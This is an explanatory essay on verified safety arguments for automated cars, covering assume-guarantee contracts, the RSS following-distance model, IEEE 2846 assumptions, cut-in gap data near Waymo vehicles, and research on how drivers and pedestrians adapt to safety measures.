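# How People Adapt to Autonomous Systems, and How to Keep a Verified Safety Argument True When They Do

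## What a verified safety argument takes for granted about people

Autonomous systems, such as automated cars, delivery robots and some drones, are machines that sense their surroundings and choose their actions without a person directing each one. Before such a machine goes into service, its developers have to show that it is acceptably safe. They do this with a safety argument, which many industries call a safety case. It consists of a structured claim with its evidence and assumptions. Some of the evidence comes from tests and driving records. Where they can, developers add a mathematical proof that the control software never brings the machine into a dangerous state.

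Every such proof relies on assumptions about the world outside the machine, and many of these concern people, such as how closely other drivers cut in, whether a pedestrian looks before stepping off the curb, and whether the person in the driver's seat is watching the road. People learn, and after some months among automated cars they may behave differently than they did when engineers wrote those assumptions down. A proof that was sound on the day of release may then no longer apply to the street, even though the software is unchanged.

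### Verifying a controller

The controller is the part of the machine that turns measurements into commands, such as a command to brake. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose those commands. Verifying a controller means proving something about every situation in a stated set, including situations nobody has tested.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, do this for controllers that are neural networks. They specify the states in which the system may start, the equations for how it changes from one moment to the next, and the states that count as unsafe. Their software then works forward in time, computing for each step a set that contains every state the system could have reached by then. If none of these sets overlaps with the unsafe states, the system is safe in the sense of the proof. An overlap is inconclusive, because the sets are somewhat too large and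 the overlapping part may contain no state the system can reach.

One of their test problems is a cruise control that follows another car. The automated car starts at about 30 meters per second (108 km/h). The other car starts 79 to 100 meters ahead, moving slightly faster, and then brakes on a constant command. For five seconds, the automated car must keep a gap of at least 10 meters plus 1.4 times its own speed in meters per second, which comes to 52 meters at the start. The software proved in half a second that it does.

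The proof covers only a driver who starts within a narrow band of speeds, brakes in one particular way and stays in lane, with no other traffic. It does not cover a car that moves in from the next lane, eight meters ahead. These limits are reasonable in a problem meant for comparing verification tools, but a developer could not apply the result to a real road. Even small changes to the driver ahead can matter. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier verification tool, reports that the safety of a very similar cruise control depended on the starting speed of the car ahead.

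### Why a proof needs assumptions

Without some assumption about other people, there is often no safety guarantee to prove. If a driver swerves in half a meter ahead and brakes hard, no controller can prevent the collision. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) addresses this problem for software that a computer constructs directly from a specification. First versions of a specification are often impossible to meet, commonly because their assumptions about the surroundings are incomplete. The paper's method adds an assumption that makes the specification achievable and keeps it as weak as it can, to exclude as little as possible of what the surroundings might do. It makes sense to keep assumptions about people weak too, since the proof does not cover any behavior they exclude.

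Engineers also make assumptions to reduce the computation that verification needs. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruise control that receives four signals: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the verification software has to follow all sixteen combinations each time the signals change, and the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. An engineer might therefore leave out the combinations in which the driver presses both pedals at once. If the cruise control software crashes when both pedals are down, the proof will still succeed, but the real system will crash when a driver presses both.

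### The assume-guarantee contract

An environment assumption is a statement about the world outside the system that the proof takes as true. The guarantee is what the proof shows about the system as long as that assumption holds. Together they form an assume-guarantee contract, written (A, G). *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to a component's datasheet, which lists what the component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers if those needs are met.

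The formal definition works with sets of behaviors, a behavior being one possible history of the system and its surroundings. A contains the behaviors in which the assumption holds, and G those in which the guarantee holds. A component M is the set of all behaviors it can show. It meets the contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Each of the component's behaviors either satisfies the guarantee G or falls outside the assumption A. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a thesis chapter from the California Institute of Technology, uses this form. Engineers also write it as A ⇒ G, "if A, then G". *Pacti* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, in which the component must deliver the guarantee in every environment that satisfies the assumption.

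*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives an example of a contract that requires a component to produce an output between 10 and 11 when its input is between 2 and 3. An output of 40 breaks the contract if the input is 2.5 but not if it is 7, because the contract doesn't restrict outputs for inputs outside that range.

For an automated car, the assumption might be that other drivers leave a certain amount of room when they cut in, and the guarantee might be that the car does not hit them. Each can hold or fail, which gives four cases.

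| Other drivers leave the assumed room | The car avoids a collision | The car meets the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

In the last row a collision occurs and the contract still holds. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, object to this. Their example is an air traffic system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the system could stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification. They list four things to want from a system, and the standard method secures only one, correctness while the assumption holds. It does not require the system to do as well as it can once the assumption has failed, or to help its surroundings keep to the assumption.

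If an assumption is false, the car may well still brake in time, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. A safety argument that relies on the proof has then lost that support without any visible sign.

When a safety argument depends on an assumption about another engineered part, the maker of that part can guarantee it. If the controller assumes that the brakes respond within a certain time, the brake maker can guarantee that time, and the brakes' contract then supports the controller's. Nobody can give such a guarantee for pedestrians. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that developers can verify the guarantee before release but cannot settle the assumption until the environment is fixed. An environment made up of people is never fixed in that sense, because people keep learning.

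### How an assumption about people can be wrong

An assumption can be wrong from the start. With the cruise control with two pedals, some drivers pressed both pedals before anyone wrote the proof, but the engineers had not considered those drivers. Better observation before release can find such errors.

The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a program that computes distance traveled from a stream of readings, each with a time, a latitude and a longitude. After a sensor upgrade adds altitude to each reading, one version of the program treats the altitude as the time of the next reading. Similarly, a new school on an automated car's route could bring children to a crossing that mostly adults used before. Developers have to watch for such changes even though the car's policy did not cause them.

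Finally, people can change their behavior because of the machine. They learn how it responds, from experience or from others, and act on what they learn. Policy-induced distribution shift is the technical name for a change in the behavior of people around the system that is caused by a change in the system's own policy. Putting automated cars on a street where there were none counts as a change in policy. The rest of the discussion concerns this failure, in which the machine itself undermines the assumption.

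This problem is harder to deal with than the others for two reasons. Even careful observation before release cannot find it, because people have not yet encountered the machine they will learn from. And when an engineer corrects the policy, people have something new to learn, so the corrected assumption may also go out of date.

The theory of contracts has a related problem. Bloem and colleagues imagine a coach who promises the owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Similarly, software that a computer builds from a specification may satisfy it by forcing the surroundings to break the assumption. An automated car that always gives way does not do this. It avoids every collision it can, but other drivers may learn from this that they need not leave it much room.

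If drivers cut in more closely two years after release than originally estimated, that estimate may have been poor, traffic may have become denser, or drivers may have learned something about the car. These causes are hard to tell apart from the cut-in distance alone.

### Reaction and adaptation

Some responses to a machine are only reactions, not the kind of change that matters here. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross the road when an approaching car speeds up, and she stops. She is responding to what the car is doing now, and she is following a rule that stays the same, something like "cross if the car is far away or slowing down". If the same car did the same thing tomorrow, she would stop again.

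Suppose instead that automated cars of one make pass her house every day, and every one stops for her. After a month, when she sees one coming, she crosses without checking whether it will stop. This is an adaptation, because experience has changed the rule itself.

Let s be the situation and r the person's rule, so that her behavior is r(s). In a reaction, s changes and r does not. In an adaptation, experience replaces r with a new rule r′, so the same s leads to different behavior. A clean test would put the same person in the same situation twice, with some weeks of experience in between. Few traffic studies can do this, because researchers seldom know who the passers-by are or what those people have encountered before.

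Engineers can write a fixed rule such as r into their model of the surroundings, and the proof then covers the whole exchange between car and pedestrian, including her stopping when the car speeds up. Once she adapts, she no longer follows r. The proof is still correct about pedestrians who do, but it no longer covers her. An assumption could in principle allow for learning as well, if engineers knew what people are able to learn and how much that would change their behavior.

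### The people concerned

Assumptions about people fall on several groups, who meet the machine in different ways.

- Pedestrians and cyclists deal with it from outside and without protection. A proof may assume that they look before crossing, or that they do not step out at less than a certain distance. Their accepted gap, the distance or time that a person judges sufficient to cross, is what engineers usually try to measure.
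- Other drivers share the lane with it. They follow it, pull out in front of it and cut in. Some may turn to exploitation, which means taking advantage of a machine because one expects it to give way.
- Supervisors watch the automation and take over when it fails. They may slip into complacency, watching less closely than the task requires because the system has been reliable so far.

For supervisors, the assumption is written into law. UN Regulation No 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains in charge, starts from the position that drivers are always responsible and "shall permanently monitor" the surroundings and the system. Bloem and colleagues advise skepticism about assumptions of this type, including those about parts of a system whose function a human operator carries out.

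Feeling better protected can also lead any of these people to take more risk, which researchers call risk compensation.

### The running example: a car that cuts in

An automated car is driving at about 50 km/h when a driver in the next lane cuts in ahead of it. The automated car has to slow down enough to restore a safe distance. Nothing in the car is broken, and its sensors have detected the maneuver correctly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses an aggressive cut-in like this to explain what it calls behavioral safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from how a fully working automated car responds to and interacts with traffic.

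The figures come from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which used recordings made by Waymo's automated cars in American cities. It reports 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, at a median speed of 51.7 km/h, and 3,172 ahead of ordinary cars nearby. The median gap at entry was 7.58 meters ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 meters ahead of the others.

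They also replay one cut-in step by step. The other car begins its lane change 12 meters ahead of the Waymo car. As it crosses into the lane, the gap is 7.6 meters, and because its driver is starting to brake, the Waymo car is closing at 3 meters per second. At that rate the cars would touch in 2.5 seconds, which is called the time to collision. When the merge is complete, the gap is 5 meters and the time to collision is 1.1 seconds. Three seconds later the speeds match and the gap is 5.5 meters. This merge took 2.5 seconds, much longer than the median of 0.6 seconds for cut-ins in the data.

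European and other regulators have written an assumption for this maneuver. UN Regulation No 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help, up to 60 km/h in the version that *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes. According to the text on the legal database Lexploria, the system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if that car is slower than the automated car and holds its speed, its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision exceeds a set value. In conditions that the rules do not specify, the system must do as well as "a competent and careful human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulated driver of this kind to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

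The driver in the replay braked after entering the lane and so did not hold a steady speed. The regulation does not apply on American roads, but if it did, this ordinary cut-in would not meet its specific conditions, and the more general standard would apply.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. In "purposeful exploitation", drivers know that the automated car will not contest the space, so they deliberately take gaps that they would refuse in front of a human driver. In "implicit recalibration", its smooth braking has led them to feel, without thinking about it, that a short gap is less dangerous. Both would be adaptations, because the driver's rule has changed. But Alhuraish and colleagues also concede that the Waymo car keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, and that this space may itself make shorter gaps possible. In that case, drivers who had learned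 nothing would be applying their old rule to a different situation. Each recording lasts only 9.1 seconds and contains nothing about a driver's earlier encounters with automated cars, so the two-meter difference does not yet prove that drivers have learned.

A developer also can't tell from a shorter median gap whether drivers break a particular contract's assumption more often. If the contract assumes that drivers leave at least 10 meters, 68.0 percent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car would break that assumption, compared with 51.8 percent of those ahead of ordinary cars. If the limit is 5 meters, the order reverses, with 9.1 percent for the Waymo car and 14.4 percent for ordinary cars.

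## Stating the assumption about people so that it can be checked

Whether drivers keep to an assumption can depend on the exact number in it, as with the 5- and 10-meter limits on cut-ins. An assumption such as "other drivers behave sensibly" contains no number, so no recording of traffic could show it is false. A checkable assumption specifies a group of people, something measurable they do, and a limit on it.

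"No car ahead brakes harder than 10 m/s²" is a weaker assumption than the same statement with 8 m/s², because it also allows for a car that brakes at 9. (At 8 m/s², a car loses 8 meters per second of speed every second.) A weaker assumption is more likely to stay true when people change their habits, but the automated car must then drive more cautiously to be ready for a wider range of behavior.

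Much of the work on such limits goes back to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving automation. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they argue that nobody could drive while planning for the worst that others might do, so both human and automated drivers must make reasonable assumptions about the worst case.

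### Kinds of assumption

Tire grip limits how hard a car can brake, whatever its driver has learned, but the exact limit is less certain. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that manufacturers design most vehicles to brake at no more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some owners fit better brakes or tires. If a developer sets the limit lower, at 8 m/s² for example, the assumption also depends on drivers seldom braking harder than that. That habit could change if drivers came to expect the car behind to always stop in time.

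Other assumptions rely on a rule of the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the sidewalk, so it can drive at normal speed. If she steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. Pedestrians who have learned that automated cars stop for everyone may be more willing to cross on red, which would make the assumption fail more often. Without the assumption, a car with a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s² would have to slow to about 26 km/h wherever people stand at the curb, to be sure of stopping for someone who steps out 10 meters ahead.

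A bound on reasonable behavior excludes things that people can do but a careful person would not, such as cutting in so closely that the car behind cannot stop. Adaptation can change what counts as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their bounds on the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others, and they describe the social norms behind it as "fluid". If close cut-ins become ordinary, a court may stop regarding them as reckless. A bound that excludes more behavior lets the automated car drive at a normal pace, but the proof then covers fewer of the cut-ins that happen.

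A developer can also use a measured distribution, such as "nine in ten drivers leave at least 5 meters", the gaps pedestrians accept, or the number of people per hour who cross away from a crosswalk. This kind of assumption is the easiest to check, since the developer can repeat the measurement. But it describes only the people whom researchers observed, at that time and around that machine. It also leaves some cases uncovered. If a limit holds in 99 percent of cut-ins, a fleet that meets 10,000 cut-ins a day will meet about 100 that the proof does not cover. Choosing a limit that holds in 99.9 percent reduces this to about ten, but the cars then have to cope with shorter gaps.

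For supervisors, the quantity is attention or takeover time. The monitoring duty in UN Regulation No 171 states what drivers ought to do, but a developer would need a prediction to check, such as "when the car asks the driver to take over, she steers or brakes within four seconds". Complacency can lengthen that time without anyone noticing, because it can't be observed in a driver who is never asked to take over. To allow more time, the car has to recognize trouble earlier. At 52 km/h it travels 58 meters in four seconds and 144 meters in ten.

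### The minimum following distance in RSS

RSS begins with a car that follows another on a single lane. The car behind should keep enough distance that it can still stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the minimum distance d as

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The illustrative values below describe city traffic at about 52 km/h.

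| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the automated car, which is behind | 14.4 m/s |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 14.4 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the automated car | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least braking it applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The greatest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the automated car is still accelerating when the car ahead brakes. It covers 7.45 meters during the response time (the first two terms) and then 29.6 meters while braking from 15.4 m/s to a stop. The car ahead needs 13.0 meters to stop, so the automated car must start at least 24.1 meters behind it.

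The proof that the automated car never hits the car ahead repeats the same argument for each dangerous situation. While the distance is above d, the automated car may drive freely. When the distance falls below d, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the car must make a "proper response". It may continue for at most ρ seconds, accelerating by no more than a, and then must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Because d already allows for the worst case, this braking prevents a collision and returns the car to a safe situation before the next dangerous one begins.

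Of the six quantities, the automated car measures the two speeds, and its engineers are responsible for ρ, a and b. Only B is an assumption about another driver, though the proof also assumes that the car ahead does not reverse. With B at 5 m/s², the distance falls to 16.4 meters. If the developer sets no limit on B, the distance rises to 37.1 meters, because the formula then gives the distance needed behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that keeping that distance would not allow normal traffic. They also accept that the automated car cannot know the true value of B, and that the proof no longer holds if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. They therefore want regulators to set such values for everyone.

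### A cut-in at eight meters

Suppose a driver moves in from the next lane, 8 meters ahead of the automated car. This gap is close to the median ahead of Waymo's cars and 16 meters shorter than the formula requires. Both cars are traveling at 14.4 m/s, and the driver brakes at 8 m/s² once in the lane.

If the automated car does only the minimum, accelerating for half a second and then braking at 4 m/s², it hits the other car after about 1.5 seconds while going 32 km/h faster. If it holds its speed for that half second and then brakes at 8 m/s² as well, it stops with 0.8 meters to spare. From 7 meters, it would hit the other car even if it did this.

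RSS has a separate rule for cut-ins. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so the situation becomes dangerous when their sideways distance is no longer safe. Each car must then stop moving toward the other. The automated car is not moving sideways, so only the driver in the next lane has to act, by breaking off her lane change. If she continues, she has not responded properly and is responsible if the cars collide.

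When the other driver fails to respond properly, the automated car must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. That could mean braking harder than the minimum, and Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) says it could also mean leaving the lane. If no such action exists, the cars collide, and the automated car has done everything RSS requires.

RSS therefore offers two guarantees, with different assumptions. The first, that no collisions happen, holds only if all road users follow the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up paper, repeats this condition. The second is that the automated car is never responsible for a collision. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states this as a theorem about any car that follows the policy, and the theorem does not assume that others drive carefully.

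The choice between the two guarantees matters if people adapt. Suppose drivers learn to cut in more closely ahead of automated cars, and collisions become more frequent as a result. The guarantee about responsibility would still be true, so a safety argument that relies on it would appear sound while more people were hurt. The guarantee about collisions would no longer apply, because its assumption would be false. With the values used here, that assumption was false even before anyone could adapt, because more than half of the cut-ins ahead of ordinary cars also left less than 10 meters. Anyone judging a safety argument that cites RSS should ask which guarantee it relies on.

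Checking the mathematics more carefully does not help with this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that controllers that follow RSS are safe in a model of the physics, then turns to the remaining problem of detecting on the road when the proof applies.

### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that issues technical standards, published IEEE 2846 in April 2022. The standard requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about other road users in any "safety-related model" for automated driving, a term that includes RSS.

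An overview that IEEE (2022) presented that January, when the text was still a draft, shows how the set works. For each of seven driving situations, and for each type of road user, it names the movements on which the developer has to assume a limit. Four of the situations are these:

| Situation | Limits that the developer assumes |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard that road user brakes |
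| Driving next to one | Its sideways speed and acceleration, and its response time |
| Driving with one close behind | How hard it accelerates, how hard it brakes at the least, and its response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing ahead | Speed, how quickly the person changes direction, and response time |

The overview gives the limits as symbols and leaves the values to the developer. Regulation offered little help at the time. IEEE found two precedents, and the clearer one is a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that limit in the example above would lengthen the RSS distance from 24.1 to 26.7 meters.

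Research doesn't settle the values either. In a companion review of 30 documents, pedestrian speeds range from averages of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at intersections to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across the road. Crossing a 3.5-meter lane takes 1.8 seconds at 1.9 m/s but only 0.3 seconds at 12.4 m/s, and a car that allowed for the higher speed everywhere could hardly pass a pedestrian.

The standard instead gives a test for which behavior to include. Behavior is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition allows for adaptation. If people cross on red more often once automated cars are common, a developer who ignored that behavior before would have to include it, but somebody has to measure the rate again to find this out.

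IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for applying the standard, covers choosing and validating values. According to IEEE's summary (2024), it also covers updating assumptions "across the temporal evolution of a scenario". A road scenario usually lasts seconds, so this means, for example, revising what to expect of a cyclist as she approaches. The summary does not mention revising the values as road users gain experience over months.

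According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which adds situations and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo and Zoox, and regulators attend only occasionally as observers, so much of the judgment about what is reasonable to expect of the public comes from the industry that relies on that judgment.

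### The criticism of RSS

Koopman and two colleagues examined the RSS formula in a project that Intel funded. One of the colleagues, Weast, worked at Intel, and Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet. The three researchers confirmed the formula for common situations and then looked for cases in which it fails.

One is a crash in the middle of braking, which the formula can miss because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the car behind has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be safely behind the other car's even though the two would collide before they stop. If the automated car in the example above counts on braking at 8 m/s² and assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of 1.5 meters. But the automated car closes in by 2.9 meters during the response time and the first second or so of braking,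 so it hits the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases and use the larger of the two distances.

Their broader objection concerns the values. For two cars at 90 km/h, they calculate safe distances from 1.4 meters, where the car behind brakes far better than the one ahead, to 727 meters, where the car behind is on ice and the one ahead has excellent grip. No single worst-case value would be usable, and choosing a milder limit that usually holds, then treating it as certain, "simply buries the problem". They also list events that violate the formula's assumptions, including a cut-in in which a vehicle suddenly appears too close.

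They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as dry, flat highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Engineers prove the car safe within the limits of each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its region. In two of their examples, the car would expect pedestrians it cannot yet see near a stadium after a match, and it would expect a child and slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street.

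Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their 2017 paper answers part of the criticism. Its proof assumes that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum braking, which rules out the crash in the middle of braking. The formula omits this condition, so a developer who copies only the formula can miss it. The team had already conceded that any limit on braking may prove false. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the choice of values in similar terms, as a way to set the balance between safety and usefulness, which may differ between cultures.

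Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* also provides evidence for the model. It applies RSS to 37 types of situation that led to about 99.4 percent of American light-vehicle crashes, according to research by the US road safety agency. The aim is to show that people would consider a driver's response proper if it is proper under RSS. This supports how RSS assigns responsibility, but it provides little evidence of how often people will behave as RSS assumes, and the crash data date from 2004, when the public had no experience of automated cars.

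Both sides accept that the proof depends on values that nobody can know for certain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a regulator to fix these values, whereas Koopman and colleagues want them to depend on the conditions. A value fixed by regulation gives every developer the same basis, but it doesn't change with drivers' behavior until someone revises it. Setting limits for smaller regions could in principle account for experience, with different limits for streets where people have lived among automated cars for a year, but the developer would still need measurements from those streets.

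### A template for one assumption

An assumption that others can check needs six entries. The example uses the recordings of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | Drivers who move from the next lane into the automated car's lane on American city streets |
| What quantity | The distance between the two cars at the moment when the other car enters the lane |
| What bound | Less than 5 meters in no more than 10 percent of cut-ins |
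| From what data | 706 recorded cut-ins at a median speed of 51.7 km/h, of which 9.1 percent left less than 5 meters |
| Under which policy | The Waymo software in use during the recordings, which kept a longer distance from the car ahead than ordinary drivers did |
| What would show it false | In a new sample of 706 cut-ins on similar streets, 87 or more of less than 5 meters |

The last entry needs a margin because two samples of the same drivers will differ by chance. If the true share were exactly 10 percent and the cut-ins were independent, chance would produce 87 or more about one time in forty.

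Developers can easily forget to record the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a reason to record it in their discussion of simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one policy almost perfectly, and engineers then replace that policy with one that very occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. The simulator doesn't model this confusion, because it never arose under the old policy, so its predictions for the new one may be wrong. Measurements of people have the same limitation. If Waymo shortened the distance its cars keep, the 9.1 percent figure would describe drivers' behavior around a policy no longer in use.

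A single entry is rarely enough to support a guarantee. At 52 km/h, if a driver cuts in 5 meters ahead and immediately brakes hard, the automated car avoids a collision only if it responds within 0.35 seconds and brakes just as hard. The developer therefore needs another entry for how hard drivers brake after they cut in. The safety argument also has to cover cut-ins of less than 5 meters separately, because this assumption allows up to one in ten cut-ins to be that close.

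## Working out who can learn what from the machine

Before release, a developer cannot observe how people will adapt to the machine, but can work out who could learn something about it, what they would gain by acting on that knowledge, and which assumption in the safety argument would then fail.

### From a first encounter to a false assumption

Adaptation takes several steps. Suppose a driver notices that the car in the next lane is automated, or a friend tells her how such cars behave. She concludes that the car will brake if she moves in ahead of it. Because she is in a hurry, she cuts in with a gap of 4 meters where she would have let an ordinary car pass. Once enough drivers do the same, more than 10 percent of cut-ins leave less than 5 meters, and the assumption in the template is false. The assumption may still hold if a step is missing, for example if drivers cannot tell which cars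 are automated.

Road safety researchers studied the conditions for such changes long before automated cars existed, mostly for equipment in a driver's own car. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews their work, including a framework that Hedlund proposed in 2000. Hedlund expects people to adapt to a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects how they drive or how safe they feel, they have a motive to behave differently, and they are free to do so.

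Anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer, are harder to notice than the sensors on an automated car's roof. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, a study by the US road safety agency, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) cite a national telephone survey in which 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their own car had ABS. They ask how drivers could be adapting to something that many knew very little about.

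People also learn more easily from what they can feel. Lund and O'Neil, whom Vrolix cites, suggested in 1986 that a measure that makes a crash less likely often gives the driver immediate feedback, whereas one that protects her in a crash usually gives none. A driver notices better brakes when she brakes hard, but she cannot feel an airbag. A pedestrian gets immediate feedback each time an automated car stops for her, but the belief she forms may be wrong. If one company's cars have always stopped for her, she may step out in front of another company's car that responds later. A developer's assumption can therefore fail because of what people have learned from a competitor's cars.

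The gain also has to be noticeable. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* (Issues in Science and Technology) contrasts saved time, which a driver notices at once, with a safety improvement that cuts her risk of some accident from once in 100 years to once in 150. Drivers can't feel that difference, and a small increase in risk is just as hard to feel.

Hedlund points out that people have some freedom to act because the authorities do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. An automated car usually brakes for someone who cuts in, whereas a human driver may refuse to make room. Game-theoretic models of yielding can estimate how far people will exploit this braking.

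Elvik (2004) adds that people adapt more to large changes than to small ones, and more if they had already adjusted to the danger. If drivers slowed down because a road was narrow, they speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, pedestrians who wait at the curb because drivers seldom yield may no longer wait once most cars do yield.

### How quickly people learn

Some adaptation takes minutes. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes an experiment he ran with Herman on two private roads. A driver sat in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which she would still cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could restrict her car's acceleration, and she made several practice starts after each change. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they used up about three quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds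 shorter.

Smiley and Rochford gave 40 drivers a car with ABS on a test track and explained its benefits. Half of the drivers also practiced emergency braking for 30 minutes, and this group then drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster.

Other changes take months. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply because drivers felt less safe and took more care. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year.

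How quickly people learn also depends on how often they meet the machine. A commuter who changes lanes ten times a day, in a city where one car in a hundred is automated, will move in ahead of an automated car about once every ten days, so she needs more than three months to do it ten times. Someone who lives on the route of an automated taxi service may see dozens of the cars in a day. A developer who measures behavior a month after launch might therefore find that residents have adapted and commuters have not, even if both groups eventually will.

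### Peltzman on car safety rules

The idea that drivers offset safety improvements dates back to at least 1938, when Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. They reasoned that drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested this idea on the equipment that American regulators required in cars from the mid-1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, he concluded that the rules had not reduced the death rate on the roads. A larger share of accidents involved pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

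Peltzman explained this with a model in which drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", meaning more speed or less care. For a given car, the driver's risk of death rises in proportion to intensity:

risk = k · intensity

Safety equipment lowers k, say by 25 percent. If drivers change nothing, their risk falls by 25 percent. If they raise their intensity by 10 percent, it falls by only 17.5 percent (0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825). If they raise their intensity by a third, their risk does not fall at all. The equipment does not protect pedestrians, so any rise in intensity leaves them worse off. The model does not predict how much drivers will raise their intensity.

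Crandall and Graham (1984) repeated the analysis with data up to 1981 and added factors such as truck traffic and car weight. According to Vrolix, they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

### Wilde's fixed level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and if they feel safer than they need to, they drive faster or less carefully until the two match. On this theory, a safety measure has no lasting effect unless it changes the risk people accept, and a country's accident rate depends on what its population will tolerate. The standard example is Sweden's switch to driving on the right.

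If this were true of traffic around automated cars, other road users would eventually use up any extra margin the cars left them, so we could not expect any assumption based on their habits at release to last.

Critics doubt that the theory can be tested. Elvik objects that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their accepted level of risk or how researchers could measure it. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams of the American insurers' road safety institute reject Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated the theory. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report support for it, but in a simulated task where drivers could offset the change in risk through their own driving. They suggest that people may fail to restore the old level of risk when the situation does not let them do this, which matches Hedlund's condition that people must be free to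 act.

Evans proposes a way to describe the size of the response without assuming a cause:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is what engineers predict assuming nobody alters their behavior. If f is 0, the prediction was right. If f is −1, as Wilde's theory implies in the long run, the measure has no effect. Evans finds examples across the whole range.

| Measure | Result according to Evans | f |
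|---|---|---|
| Seat belt laws | Close to the expected benefit | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Studded tires, ABS, faster acceleration | Some benefit, but less than expected | Between −1 and 0 |
| Driver education, compulsory vehicle inspection | No sign of a benefit | About −1 |
| Painted crosswalks, green lights that blink before they change | Harm | Below −1 |

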